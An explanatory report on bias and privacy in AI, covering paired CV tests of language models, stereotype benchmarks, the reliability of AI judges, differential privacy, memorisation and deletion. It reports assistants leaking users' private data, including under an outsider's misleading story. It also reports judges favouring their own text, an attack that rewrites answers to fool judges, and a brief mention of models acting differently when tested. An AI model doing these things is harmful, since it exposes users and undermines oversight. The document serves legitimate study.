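One algorithm searches for subgroups the model treats unfairly, and a second adjusts the model to reduce the violation. The two alternate until the search finds no violation above a set limit. The amount of data required depends on how complicated the rules defining the subgroups are, not directly on how many subgroups there are, so a lender can check thousands of overlapping subgroups with far less data than separate studies would need. The search is computationally intractable in the worst case, but ordinary machine-learning methods often do it well enough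 in practice.

Because disparities are weighted by subgroup size, a subgroup with 2% of the population and a rate 30 points too high counts the same as one with 60% and a rate one point too high. Very small subgroups can therefore suffer large disparities within the allowed limit, and no method can make up for having so little data about them.

Multicalibration, which Úrsula Hébert-Johnson and co-authors introduced in 2018, does something similar for calibration. An algorithm looks for a subgroup whose members with a given score have the outcome noticeably more or less often than the score implies. It corrects their scores and searches again. Each correction makes the scores more accurate overall, so the process has to end. In the earlier example, where men with a score of 0.3 had a 40% risk and women with the same score had a 20% risk, it would change their scores to 0.4 and 0.2. This partly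 answers Hu's objection to calibration, for subgroups that are large enough and in the chosen family. But the corrected score depends on sex, which American lending law forbids.

Both methods also carry over any flaw in the recorded outcome. Multicalibration would have made the hospital software's cost predictions accurate for every large subgroup, such as older Black women or younger white men, but the software would still have ranked Black patients behind white patients who were less ill.

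## Whether language models can apply an anti-bias standard

The checks described so far compare numbers, such as refusal rates and scores. Many organisations also want to keep bias out of text, such as a chatbot's advice or a screener's comments on a CV, and text usually has no recorded outcome. Language models write some of this text, and companies also use them to check it. Anyone who relies on them needs to know whether a model follows an anti-bias standard in its own answers, and whether it can detect when another system has broken one.

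### The same CV under two names

The simplest way to test a model's own decisions for bias is the paired test, the method Bertrand and Mullainathan used on human employers. A researcher asks the model whether to interview each of two applicants whose CVs differ only in the name, and compares the interview rates over many such pairs. The researcher doesn't need to know the correct decision, because the two applicants are equally qualified, but does need many pairs. If changing the name changes the decision in one pair out of ten, the researcher can measure the gap in interview rates to within about six percentage points with 100 pairs, and to within about 0.4 points with 24,000.

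*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) reports a test of 14 models on 24,024 pairs each. Every model released in 2024 or later showed either no racial gap or a gap in the opposite direction from the older models. The results for sex were similar. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) reviews earlier tests, including one by Rozado in which nearly all of 22 models favoured women across 70 professions. Another study in that review found that ChatGPT's assessments reproduced the gendered language of job descriptions, so the direction of the bias may depend on how an employer describes the job.

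A model that favours women fails the paired test just as one that favours men does. Developers have apparently removed the older bias from their models, but some of those models still treat equally qualified applicants differently.

Deleting names may not solve the problem, because other details on a CV suggest a person's background. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) tests this on 18 models. It adds a cultural marker, such as knowledge of Tamil, to an anonymised CV and has each model choose between that version and the original. A model that ignored the marker would pick each version half the time.

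Even a perfect result would rule out only disparate treatment. A neutral rule, such as the ten-mile limit in the earlier hiring example, treats both copies of a CV alike, so comparing them would not reveal any disparate impact.

### Seven kinds of question about stereotypes

A stereotype questionnaire tests a model's associations as well as its decisions. Researchers ask the model a standard set of questions and count how often its answers match a known stereotype. Most questionnaires use one kind of question. Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2026) used seven kinds in *Redirected, Not Removed*, with about 45,000 prompts on nine subjects, including race, gender, religion and caste.

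The opening example concerns Brahmins, traditionally the highest Hindu caste, and Chamars, whom higher castes long treated as untouchable. The model refuses to choose when a user asks whether a Brahmin or a Chamar should lead a temple committee, but it picks the Brahmin when asked to complete a sentence about a person considered pure and sacred.

The stereotype score is the number of stereotyped answers divided by the number of prompts the model answered. The table gives this score for two of the seven models and the range for all seven.

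| Task | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.4-mini | All seven models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose which of two people gets a role or resource | 91% | 100% | 91–100% |
| Say which of two sentences is more plausible | 16% | 70% | 16–82% |
| Write a short comparison of two groups | 47% | 32% | 32–98% |
| Complete a sentence about a member of a group | 87% | 57% | 57–99% |
| Choose the group that fits a description | 99% | 100% | 99–100% |
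| Choose how a story continues | 15% | 25% | 15–38% |
| Assign two people to a higher and a lower role | 48% | 7% | 7–98% |

The same model can therefore look heavily biased or hardly biased, depending on the question. A single score would hide this, so Kumar and colleagues recommend that developers report results for each kind of task separately.

Their explanation of the pattern is less convincing. They argue that safety training teaches models to avoid stereotypes when a question is obviously a test of bias, but leaves stereotyped associations in place for less obvious questions. Models that notice they are being tested are a problem for auditors, but this study is weak evidence of it, because four of the seven models gave more stereotyped answers on the two most obvious tasks (the first two rows) than on the four least obvious (the last four rows).

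Task design also affects the scores. In the last task, the prompt tells the model to go by "common societal perceptions", so a model that gives a stereotyped answer may only be following instructions. The story task offers a stereotyped, a neutral and an irrelevant continuation, so random answers would score 33%, not the 50% that Kumar and colleagues treat as neutral. In the plausibility task, the sentence about the marginalised group always comes first, so a model that tended to pick the second sentence would look fair.

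The score also leaves out prompts that a model didn't answer. GPT-OSS-120B scored 100% on the first task, but it gave usable answers to only 136 of the 2,478 prompts. One of those prompts asks which of two people should eat with the village elders, and the right response is to decline. GPT-OSS-120B gave stereotyped answers to 5% of all the prompts, and GPT-5.4-mini gave them to 50%.

One result avoids most of these problems because it compares two versions of the same task. When asked to match a caste to a description, the models refused 8.7% of prompts if the description was negative and 1.0% if it was positive. For race, they refused 13.6% and 3.4%. Training that discourages a model from insulting a group evidently doesn't stop it from assigning positive descriptions to other groups instead.

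### How an AI judge works

A developer turns a language model into an AI judge by writing a prompt that contains the standard, such as a list of forbidden generalisations, and the text to assess. The model replies with a verdict or a score, often with reasons, and ordinary software acts on the result. Some judges assess one text at a time, and others pick the better of two.

Nobody programs an AI judge with the exact boundary between a fair answer and a biased one, so a developer has to find that boundary by comparing the judge's verdicts with people's. The percentage of verdicts that match can overstate how well they agree about bias. If a person and an AI judge each mark ten of the same 100 chatbot answers as biased, their verdicts match on 80 answers even if they marked none of the same ones.

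| | Judge: biased | Judge: fair |
|---|---|---|
| Person: biased | 5 | 5 |
| Person: fair | 5 | 85 |

They agree on 90 answers out of 100, yet the judge missed half of those the person considered biased. Agreement is high mainly because most of the answers are fair. If both had marked ten answers at random, they would still have agreed on 82 on average, since 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82. Cohen's kappa, the usual correction, takes the agreement beyond chance and divides it by the most that was possible:

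κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. A judge that called every answer fair would also agree with the person 90% of the time, but its kappa would be 0.

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) reports kappa for 21 judges, all released by March 2026, calculated from about 541,000 judgments. One of its three benchmarks, MT-Bench, consists of pairs of chatbot answers for which human experts recorded a preference or a tie. The judges' raw agreement with the experts was between 79% and 85%, but kappa was 33.8 to 41.3 points lower.

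Chance accounts for only part of the gap between raw agreement and kappa, because raw agreement leaves out the pairs that the experts considered tied, whereas kappa includes them. For a judge with 85% raw agreement and a kappa of 0.48, the gap is 37 points. If chance agreement is about one third, as Norman and colleagues assume, that kappa corresponds to 65% agreement with ties included. So about 20 of the 37 points come from the ties and 17 from chance.

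On the other two benchmarks, the average gaps were 24 and 10 points, and the best judges did well. On JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively correct, Claude Opus 4.6 reached a kappa of 0.88 and Mixtral 8x22B reached 0.27. Doing well on one benchmark didn't guarantee doing well on another: Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench. Norman and colleagues switched off the step-by-step reasoning that some of these models normally use, which may have lowered their scores.

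### Answer order and panels of judges

A language model that compares two answers should reach the same verdict whichever comes first. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, swapped the order of the answers in a set of deliberately tricky comparisons. The weakest of their eight judges changed 32% of its verdicts, and the stronger MiniMax models changed 12% to 15%.

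Repeating a comparison in the same order doesn't reveal whether a model favours one position. In the study by Norman and colleagues, Qwen 3 8B gave almost identical verdicts each time it repeated a comparison, but it favoured one position about 69% of the time. Claude Opus 4.6 had almost no position bias. Developers can reduce the problem by running every comparison in both orders, which doubles the number of runs.

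The order of questions in a checklist can also affect the results. Dussert (2026), in *Who judges the judges?*, had four models check chatbot replies against regulatory criteria, including data protection, and compared the results with 49 annotated cases. The models agreed with the annotations 52% to 69% of the time, and agreement fell by up to 25 points when the questions came in a different order. These models were small enough to run on a laptop, so larger ones may well do better.

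Some developers take a majority vote among several judgments. If five judges were each right 80% of the time, their majority would be right 94% of the time if their mistakes were independent, but only 80% if they all made the same mistakes. Yang and colleagues measured how closely errors coincide, on a scale from 0 for independent errors to 1 for identical ones. Repeated votes from the same model scored 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax. For the weakest judge, taking five votes instead of one raised accuracy only from 46% to 48%. Panels of different models also gained less than independent judges would have.

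Debates between a weak judge and a strong one changed the results much more, raising accuracy by up to 32 points. But the software counted an unreadable first reply as a vote for the first answer and didn't save the raw replies, so nobody can tell how much of the gain came from the debate.

Models that judge answers are also easy to mislead. In *BIASSCOPE*, Lai, Ou and colleagues (2026) had one model rewrite wrong answers to exploit a judge's weaknesses, such as a tendency to overvalue novelty. On a benchmark they built this way, four of five strong models did no better than guessing.

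### Models that choose AI-written CVs

Hiring offers an example of a judging error. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) took 2,245 CVs that people had written before AI writing tools became common and had several models write a new opening summary for each from the rest of its contents. Each model then chose between its own summary and the human one without being told which was which. The researchers randomised the order, kept the AI summaries to a typical human length and adjusted for measurable features of the writing.

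Across the major models, the bias towards their own summaries was between 67% and 82%. This bias is the probability that a model chose its own summary minus the probability that it chose the human one, so the models chose their own about 84% to 91% of the time. The experiment tested each model on text it had written itself, although Dussert describes the result as a bias towards a model's own family.

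Some apparent self-preference may be a preference for AI-written prose in general. GPT-4o strongly favoured its own summaries over human ones but did not consistently favour them over other models' summaries. DeepSeek-V3 did favour its own work, by 69 points against Llama 3.3 and 28 points against GPT-4o. *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (2026) also finds that a candidate's choice of writing tool can matter regardless of the candidate's quality.

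In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to reach the shortlist than equally qualified applicants who wrote their own summaries. Xu and colleagues tried two remedies: telling the model to ignore where a CV came from, and adding the votes of smaller models. These reduced the bias by 17% to 63%, depending on the model. Voting helped here because the smaller models had less of the bias.

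### When judging errors become discrimination

Most of this evidence concerns errors that could affect anyone, not bias against protected groups. A judge's preference for the first answer does not harm any particular group if the order is random, but it could if an employer submitted applications in alphabetical order, because surnames differ between ethnic groups.

A preference for AI-written CVs could also disadvantage one group more than another. Suppose a screener shortlists 16% of applicants who use its own model and 10% of equally qualified applicants who don't, which is the largest effect in the simulations. If 80% of group B and 40% of group A use that model, the screener will shortlist 14.8% of group B and 12.4% of group A. The ratio is 0.84, so the employer passes the four-fifths rule. A paired test that changes only the names on the CVs would not detect this disparity either.

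In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing for group bias. They added a line about the author to otherwise identical answers and had AI judges score them from 1 to 10. With Llama-3.1-8B as the judge, attributing an answer to someone from a disliked group lowered its score by 0.9 points on average, and by about two points on questions about social matters. But their example of a disliked group is extremists, whom discrimination law doesn't protect as such. A note that most reviewers had found the answer unhelpful lowered scores more, by 1.6 points. The experiment is good evidence that irrelevant labels affect a judge's scores, but not that judges mark down women or ethnic minorities.

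The researchers also used the judge's internal activity to predict when a misleading label would lower its score. Given one answer whose score would fall and one whose score wouldn't, their method correctly identified which was which 82% of the time on unfamiliar subjects, compared with 63% for a language model that read only the text. A company with access to the model's internals could use such a signal to send doubtful cases to a person.

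### Agreement with people on stereotypes

The best evidence in favour of AI judges comes from the stereotype study by Kumar and colleagues, in which GPT-5.4-mini judged the answers to the three open-ended tasks and two of the authors labelled 150 of the same answers. The judge agreed with the authors on whether an answer contained a stereotype nearly as closely as the authors agreed with each other (kappa of 0.79 versus 0.87).

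This result has limits. The two people had helped design the study, so they probably shared an understanding of what counts as a stereotype that outside reviewers might not have. GPT-5.4-mini was also one of the seven models under test, so it judged some of its own answers. 150 answers spread over nine subjects are too few to show whether the judge is worse at recognising prejudice about caste than about gender.

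### Drafting evidence for the Racial Justice Act

Another promising but narrower use of language models involves California's Racial Justice Act of 2020. The Act lets defendants challenge convictions and sentences with the kind of statistical evidence that the US Supreme Court found insufficient in *McCleskey*. Few defendants can pay for a statistician, and a state committee found only three cases in which a trial court had reached the merits of a statistical claim after hearing evidence.

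*Can LLMs Synthesize Court-Ready Statistical Evidence?* (Komarla, 2026) describes a free platform, founded by Komarla, that holds 95,000 prison records. A lawyer chooses which cases to compare. Ordinary code calculates the racial disparities, because language models often get statistics wrong. GPT-5-mini then turns the figures into a report for the lawyer to review.

People with training in statistics gave 30 of these reports an average score of 0.76 out of 1. The AI judge, which was the same model that had written the reports, gave them a lower average of 0.71. The reports did worst at explaining whether the samples were large and balanced enough, where the human reviewers gave them about 0.6. An opposing lawyer would probably look for that weakness. All the reports got full marks for attributing disparities to systemic causes instead of inherent criminality, but Komarla had told the model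 to do this, and the figures alone can't establish the cause.

Language models are well suited to a division of labour in which code measures a disparity, the model explains it and a court decides whether it is unlawful.

### Checkers that revise unfair answers

Parziale, Pontillo and colleagues (2027, *Architecting Fairness-Aware LLM Interactions*) built a system to correct unfair answers before users receive them. One model drafts an answer. A second, which receives the answer but not the user's question, checks it against 15 rules, including a ban on classifying people by sensitive attributes. If it finds a violation, it names the rule and quotes the offending words, and a third model rewrites the answer. The checking and rewriting repeat until the second model approves the answer.

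Researchers tested eight combinations of GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 on 262 prompts they had selected for provoking biased answers. Every answer eventually passed. Most needed a few rounds, but one took 144.

The 100% pass rate follows from the design, since the cycle stopped only when the judge approved the answer, and the study reports no human check of the final answers. If the judge had a 5% chance of wrongly approving an unfair answer in each round, and the rewrites improved nothing, about 40% of unfair answers would still pass within ten rounds and almost all within 144. The number of violations also depended heavily on the judge. When Claude wrote the answers and GPT-4o mini revised them, the checker found 445 violations with Claude as the judge and 1,763 with GPT-4o mini as the judge.

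A checker that reads one answer at a time also can't detect unequal treatment. If a chatbot tells men to negotiate a higher salary and women to accept the first offer, each answer may satisfy all 15 rules. Finding the difference requires a paired test, which compares the answers to prompts that are identical except for the user's gender.

### A trial that would settle the question

A convincing trial of a language model as a judge would start with one written standard, such as a bank's rule that its chatbot must give equally useful advice to customers of every group. Researchers would collect real answers and add planted violations, including pairs of answers that look acceptable separately but not when compared. Several experts would label the answers without seeing the model's verdicts. The model would pass if its verdicts differed from the experts' labels no more often than those labels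 differed from one another, and if its rate of missed violations and its rate of false alarms were each similar across groups.

Planting violations would keep the trial small. If 2% of real answers broke the rule and the judge missed a fifth of those, researchers would need about 12,300 answers to measure the miss rate to within five percentage points. With planted violations, about 250 would be enough for each group.

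Human reviewers should assess the same cases, since a company that doesn't use an AI judge will usually rely on people. *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues, 2026) shows how this could work for recruitment. The researchers varied the features of freelancers' profiles in every combination to calculate how much weight a model gave to skills or experience and whether that weight differed between groups. They also explain how to run a comparable experiment with human recruiters.

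A runtime checker needs a further test, which the bank could run by switching the checker on for a random half of conversations and asking people who don't know which half is which to rate the answers for both fairness and usefulness. If they rated only fairness, a checker could succeed by making every answer vague. The bank would have to repeat the trial whenever it changed the model, because Yang and colleagues found that newer MiniMax releases were not reliably better judges than the ones they replaced.

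## Whether privacy rules can be enforced by machine

A bank that wants to know whether its chatbot gives biased advice needs people to label the answers, because no formula defines a biased answer. A formula does define one privacy standard, and software can provably meet it. Most privacy law, however, depends on whether a particular use of personal information was appropriate, and people have to judge that.

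### A survey that protects its respondents

Suppose the invented lender asks its 1,000 applicants in group B whether they have ever lied on a loan application. Few would admit it, so each applicant first flips a coin in private. If it lands heads, she tells the truth. If it lands tails, she flips again and answers "yes" for heads and "no" for tails, whatever the truth is. She therefore gives the true answer with probability 3/4.

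A "yes" proves little about any one applicant, because a quarter of those who never lied will also say "yes". The lender can still estimate how many lied. If 200 of the 1,000 applicants lied, it should expect 350 "yes" answers, 150 from them and 200 from the other 800. From that total, it can estimate the share who lied as 2 × (0.35 − 0.25) = 0.2.

Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and three co-authors introduced in 2006, puts a number on this protection. It is a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change what a computation releases. Let M be the computation, D a dataset, and D′ the same dataset with one person's data changed. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

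P(M(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) is in S) + δ

A smaller ε (epsilon) means more privacy, and δ (delta) is a tiny allowance for cases where the limit set by ε fails. In the survey, δ is zero. Someone who has lied says "yes" with probability 3/4, and someone who hasn't says it with probability 1/4. The ratio of these probabilities is 3, so ε = ln 3, or about 1.1.

Suppose an interviewer thinks there is a 20% chance that an applicant has lied. The applicant's "yes" triples the odds, from 1:4 to 3:4, which raises the chance to 43%. No single answer can change the odds by more than a factor of three, whatever else the interviewer knows, and analysing the answer afterwards doesn't get around this limit. *Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) gives the general rule that no later calculation on a private result can weaken the privacy guarantee, unless the calculation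 depends on the original data.

Asking again does weaken it. If the applicant flips new coins each time, the values of ε add up:

| Times asked | Total ε | Largest change in the odds | Chance that she lied, if she always says "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 3 times | 43% |
| 2 | 2.2 | 9 times | 69% |
| 5 | 5.5 | 243 times | 98% |

The same thing happens when an analyst runs many queries on one database. For long series of queries, tighter calculations give a total that grows more slowly, but it always grows. An organisation can therefore choose a total budget for ε, and software can enforce it without any judgement by refusing further queries once the budget is used up.

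### Training a language model with noise

Training software adjusts a language model in many small steps. At each step, it takes a batch of texts and calculates, for each text, a correction to the model's parameters that would help the model predict that text better. Private training shortens any correction above a fixed length, which limits the influence of each text. It then adds random noise to the sum of the corrections, which hides whether any particular text was in the batch. An accounting program adds up the privacy loss over all the steps.

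In September 2025, Google released VaultGemma, a model with one billion parameters that was then the largest open model trained this way from the start. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) reports 100,000 training steps, each using about 518,000 sequences of text. The noise had a standard deviation of about 0.6 times the most that one sequence could contribute, which is enough to obscure one sequence's contribution but small compared with the combined contributions of half a million. The resulting guarantee is ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words). An ε of 2 limits the change in the odds to a factor of about 7.4.

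The model pays for this in quality:

| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B, without privacy | GPT-2 1.5B, from 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy science questions | 52% | 71% | 51% |
| Choosing how a description continues | 39% | 61% | 48% |
| Trivia questions | 11% | 40% | 6% |

Sinha and colleagues conclude that private training now produces models about as useful as ordinary ones from roughly five years earlier. Privacy probably doesn't explain the whole difference between VaultGemma and Gemma 3, because Gemma 3 is also a newer design and VaultGemma used the training data of the older Gemma 2. Private training also costs more money because it is less stable and needs much larger batches and more computation, according to Google Research's *VaultGemma*.

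Performance on trivia drops most, which makes sense because a training method that limits the influence of each text also limits what the model can learn from a fact that appears in only a few of them. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, found that the model writes false statements instead of leaving out what it hasn't learned. They trained an older model further on Wikipedia articles too recent to be in its original data, had it write articles on the same topics, and used software to check each claim against the Wikipedia articles.

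For articles about AI, 37.7% of the claims were correct after ordinary training, 33.8% with ε = 16 and 31.6% with ε = 8. The model had scored 32.9% before this training, so at ε = 8 it had learned nothing measurable about the new topics. The difference at ε = 16 was not statistically significant for these articles, and on science topics privacy lowered the score by less than three points. But human reviewers found a larger gap than the software measured. Among the better articles, they found support in the source for 54% of the ordinary model's claims and 32% of the private model's. Ramesh and colleagues trace the errors to the noise, which flattens the model's probabilities for the next word, making wrong words more likely.

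Such errors can cause legal as well as practical problems, because privacy laws in Europe and Canada also require organisations to keep personal information accurate. A hospital that trained a model with privacy protections for its patients might get one that produces more false statements about them.

### What the guarantee leaves out

An auditor can check the calculation behind ε = 2, but the mathematics doesn't determine whether 2 is low enough. Organisations have chosen very different values. For the records of people in its 2020 redistricting data, the US Census Bureau used a total ε of 17.14, which limits the change in the odds to a factor of about 28 million. This is a worst-case limit and the real protection may be far better, but a guarantee that weak rules out very little. A law that required "differential privacy" without limiting ε would leave the most important decision, the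 value of ε, to whoever had to comply.

The guarantee also depends on what counts as one person's data. VaultGemma's guarantee protects each sequence rather than each person. If a woman's phone number appears in seven sequences, the seven limits combine to ε = 14, and the odds can change by a factor of about 1.2 million. With about a dozen sequences, δ grows so large in the standard calculation that the guarantee no longer limits anything. Sinha and colleagues say that their sampling could include the same document up to seven times and that they count repeated sequences separately. A guarantee for each person would be more useful, but a developer would have to find everything about each person in trillions of words of text to provide it.

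Differential privacy doesn't stop anyone from learning about people in general, and it isn't meant to. The invented lender could train its tool with differential privacy and still learn that members of group A default more often. It could then refuse a loan to a member of group A whose records were never in the data. Her privacy in the mathematical sense would be intact, though she may well feel that the lender has drawn conclusions about her private life.

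Finally, the guarantee applies only to training. It doesn't cover what a user types into a chatbot, the files an assistant opens for her or the notes it keeps about her between conversations. Leaks are now more likely to come from these than from training data, and a company that advertises a "privately trained" model isn't promising to protect them.

### Memorised text and the difficulty of deleting it

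Private training is meant to prevent memorisation, in which a model can reproduce parts of its training data word for word. In 2023 Milad Nasr and co-authors extracted more than 10,000 memorised passages from ChatGPT with about $200 of queries. Models are more likely to memorise text that is repeated in their training data. In 2025 A. Feder Cooper and co-authors found that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised almost all of the first Harry Potter book.

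Sinha and colleagues tested VaultGemma on about a million samples of its training data. They gave it 50 tokens from each and checked whether it continued with the next 50. They detected no memorisation, although every earlier Gemma model had shown some. *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, by Diwan, Wang and Alabi, reports a later, similar test on 14,460 passages that each appear at least five times in the Pile, a large public collection of training text. VaultGemma completed 7.6% of them exactly, compared with 10.9% for Gemma 2 2B and 10.7% for Llama 3.2 1B, neither of which was trained with differential privacy. With five attempts at each passage, VaultGemma's figure rose to 9.8%.

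Both results can be right. A random sample consists mostly of text that appears once, which the guarantee protects, while the second test used only repeated text, which it protects weakly or not at all. Diwan and colleagues also tried 200 prompts, such as the start of a sentence giving somebody's email address, and two of the replies contained details that matched a real person. Without the training data, they couldn't tell whether the model had memorised those details, so this result is only suggestive. Repeated text matters a good deal to a privacy regulator because a person's home address may well appear on many websites that copy from one another.

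Suppose that person asks the developer to delete her address. European law gives people a right to erasure, with exceptions. A company can delete a row from a database and confirm that it is gone, but in a model the influence of one text is spread over billions of parameters. The sure way to remove that influence is to retrain the model without the text, which can cost as much as the original training. In 2019 Lucas Bourtoule and co-authors proposed splitting the data among several smaller models, so that a deletion requires retraining only one, but each model then learns from less data.

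Methods that require less computation adjust the finished model until it no longer gives the unwanted answer. Regulators should be wary of these methods because compressing the model afterwards can restore much of the deleted knowledge. In a test that Zhiwei Zhang and co-authors presented in 2025, models that had undergone several such adjustments retained on average 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to have lost. The researchers then compressed the models by rounding their parameters, as many people do to run a model on a cheaper computer. The figure rose to 83%, because the adjustments had been so small that rounding undid them. Anyone who checked the models' answers only before compression would have approved a deletion that had mostly failed.

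Private training avoids part of this difficulty, because a model with a strong guarantee behaves almost as it would have if any one sequence had been left out of its training data. But it helps much less when thousands of people ask for deletion, or when one person's details appear in many places.

Companies often suppress information instead of removing it. OpenAI has built a tool that keeps specific personal details about a public figure out of ChatGPT's answers, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Backgrounder* on an investigation into the company. The company handles correction requests by having the model look up current information on the web. These measures may be enough for someone who worries only about what ChatGPT tells its users. But blocking answers doesn't change the model's parameters, so it would offer no protection if the developer published the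 model or somebody stole it.

### What privacy costs small groups

The coin-flip survey gives every respondent the same privacy, but its estimates are less accurate for smaller groups. With 1,000 people, the coin flips alone give the lender's estimate a margin of error of about 5 percentage points. With 50 people, the margin is about 24 points, so the survey would be nearly useless for a small minority.

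Private training has a similar effect. In *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy* (2019), Eugene Bagdasaryan, Omid Poursaeed and Vitaly Shmatikov trained a model to classify faces by gender, with and without differential privacy. The private version lost much more accuracy on darker-skinned faces than on lighter-skinned ones. They found that accuracy tended to fall most for groups on which an ordinary model was already less accurate.

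Part of the cause is the step that shortens long corrections. Suppose a batch contains 95 applicants from a majority and 5 from a small minority. The model predicts the majority fairly well, so each majority applicant produces a correction of length 1. It predicts the minority badly, so each minority applicant produces a correction of length 4. If the corrections within each group point the same way, the minority contributes 20 of the 115 units, or 17%. Capping every correction at length 1 reduces that to 5 units of 100. The noise then obscures those 5 units far more than the majority's 95.

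Later researchers confirmed the effect and found ways to reduce it. Tom Farrand and co-authors showed in 2020 that even a slight imbalance between groups and a loose privacy guarantee could produce unequal accuracy. Depeng Xu, Wei Du and Xintao Wu narrowed the gap by giving each group its own limit on the length of corrections, but this requires data on group membership, which lenders are often not allowed to collect. Maria Esipova and co-authors found that most of the damage occurs because shortening only the long corrections changes the direction of the average correction. Their remedy shrinks all the corrections in the same proportion and doesn't need group data.

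Other results suggest that privacy can reduce fairness only slightly when data is plentiful. Paul Mangold and co-authors proved in 2023 that, for certain simple models, the difference in fairness between a private version and an ordinary one shrinks as the dataset grows. In the same year, Leonard Berrada and co-authors at Google DeepMind took models already trained on public images and trained them privately on medical scans. The private models showed no larger gaps between demographic groups than the ordinary ones.

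So privacy doesn't always harm minorities, and a developer who reports a large gap should try these methods before concluding that the privacy guarantee makes it unavoidable. But some loss is unavoidable for very small groups. A private model must behave nearly the same whether or not any one person's record is included, so a handful of records can't change it much either. If the model can learn about a group only from those few records, it will learn little. For example, a hospital that wants a model to recognise a disease from six patients' records can't also guarantee that the model would have been almost the same without them.

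### Privacy as appropriate flow

Suppose a borrower tells the hypothetical lender that she has a gap in her income because she was treated for cancer. The loan officer needs to know this. But most people would say the lender violated her privacy if it told her employer or used the information to sell her life insurance, even though the information is the same in each case and no model leaked it.

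In 2004, the philosopher of technology Helen Nissenbaum proposed contextual integrity, a theory in which privacy means that information flows by the norms of the setting where somebody shared it. A description of a flow must specify five things: the sender, the recipient, the person the information is about, the type of information, and the terms on which it passes, such as confidentiality or a legal duty to report. Changing any one of them can make an acceptable flow wrong. A new practice that breaks an established norm is suspect, but may be justified if it serves the purposes of the setting better than the old norm did.

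Many automated privacy tools look only at the type of information. In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a small model that finds and masks personal data in text. Developers can use it to clean AI training data and other documents, according to Bloomberg Tax's *OpenAI Releases Privacy Filter Model to Redact Personal Data* (2026). The tool takes the surrounding words into account and covers eight categories, including names, addresses and passwords. It has trouble with non-English text and doesn't guarantee anonymity in the legal sense, and OpenAI recommends human review for sensitive uses, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI releases open-source model that strips personal data from text*.

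Even a very accurate filter misses identifying details in long documents. If a filter caught 98% of these details and its misses were independent, it would catch all of them in only 67% of documents that contained 20. A more basic limitation is that the filter treats the borrower's letter the same way no matter who will read it. Masking her name would prevent the loan officer from doing his job, but leaving the letter unchanged would give her no protection if the insurance department read it.

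### Assistants that share too much

Language models can at least read a description of the setting. In 2023, Niloofar Mireshghallah and co-authors tested whether models follow its norms by giving them situations in which people would keep a piece of information private. GPT-4 revealed the information in 39% of cases and ChatGPT in 57%. These models are now old, and the test consisted of questions about short stories.

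In 2024, Yijia Shao and co-authors introduced a more realistic benchmark called PrivacyLens, in which an assistant with access to a user's files has to complete a task, such as writing a message. GPT-4 leaked sensitive information in 26% of cases and Llama 3 70B in 39%, even when the instructions told them to protect privacy. The same models did much better when the researchers asked them whether sharing the information would be acceptable. A company that tests its assistant with a questionnaire about privacy could therefore overestimate how well the assistant protects privacy when carrying out tasks.

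Newer assistants remember their users, which creates another risk. A late-2025 benchmark called CIMemories gives models profiles of synthetic users with more than 100 personal attributes each, along with tasks for which some attributes are necessary and others are inappropriate to disclose. Models disclosed up to 69% of the attributes they should have withheld. GPT-5's violation rate was 0.1% after one task, but it rose to 9.6% after 40 tasks and 25.1% when the researchers ran each prompt five times. Models with fewer violations often did worse on the tasks because they also withheld information the tasks required.

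These figures grow with use, much as ε does in the coin-flip survey. A differentially private database can keep a running total and stop answering when it reaches its privacy budget, but an assistant that discloses something different on each run has no such total. A low rate in a single test is weak evidence of how much the assistant will disclose over a year of daily use.

A privacy rule can be easier to enforce if a system decides what data it may share before it deals with outsiders. In 2024 Eugene Bagdasaryan and co-authors at Google built a system in which one model sees the task and the user's data, and selects only what the task requires. A second model, which talks to outsiders, receives only that selection. When an outsider told an ordinary assistant a misleading story, the assistant's success at protecting data fell from 94% to 45%. The same attack had no effect on the divided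 system, which protected 97%, because the second model couldn't reveal data it had never received.

This design relies mostly on ordinary access controls, which a program can test completely. The first model still has to decide what a task requires, and it can be wrong. For common tasks, a bank's staff could write the lists of required information instead. Software handling a mortgage application would then always receive income and debts, but would receive a medical explanation only if the borrower agreed. Training can also help. In 2025, Guangchen Lan and co-authors reduced inappropriate disclosures by training models on about 700 synthetic examples, and the improvement carried over to PrivacyLens. All these tests depend on someone's labels of what is appropriate. People can disagree about those labels, as they do in tests of AI judges, and norms differ between families, professions and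 countries.

### Italy's annulled fine against OpenAI

Privacy violations rarely involve only one rule. In November 2024 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, fined OpenAI €15 million over the launch of ChatGPT. It found that the company had trained its models without first identifying a legal basis for using personal data, had not informed people properly and had no system for checking users' ages. It also found that OpenAI had failed to report a data breach to the Garante or to run a public information campaign the Garante had ordered.

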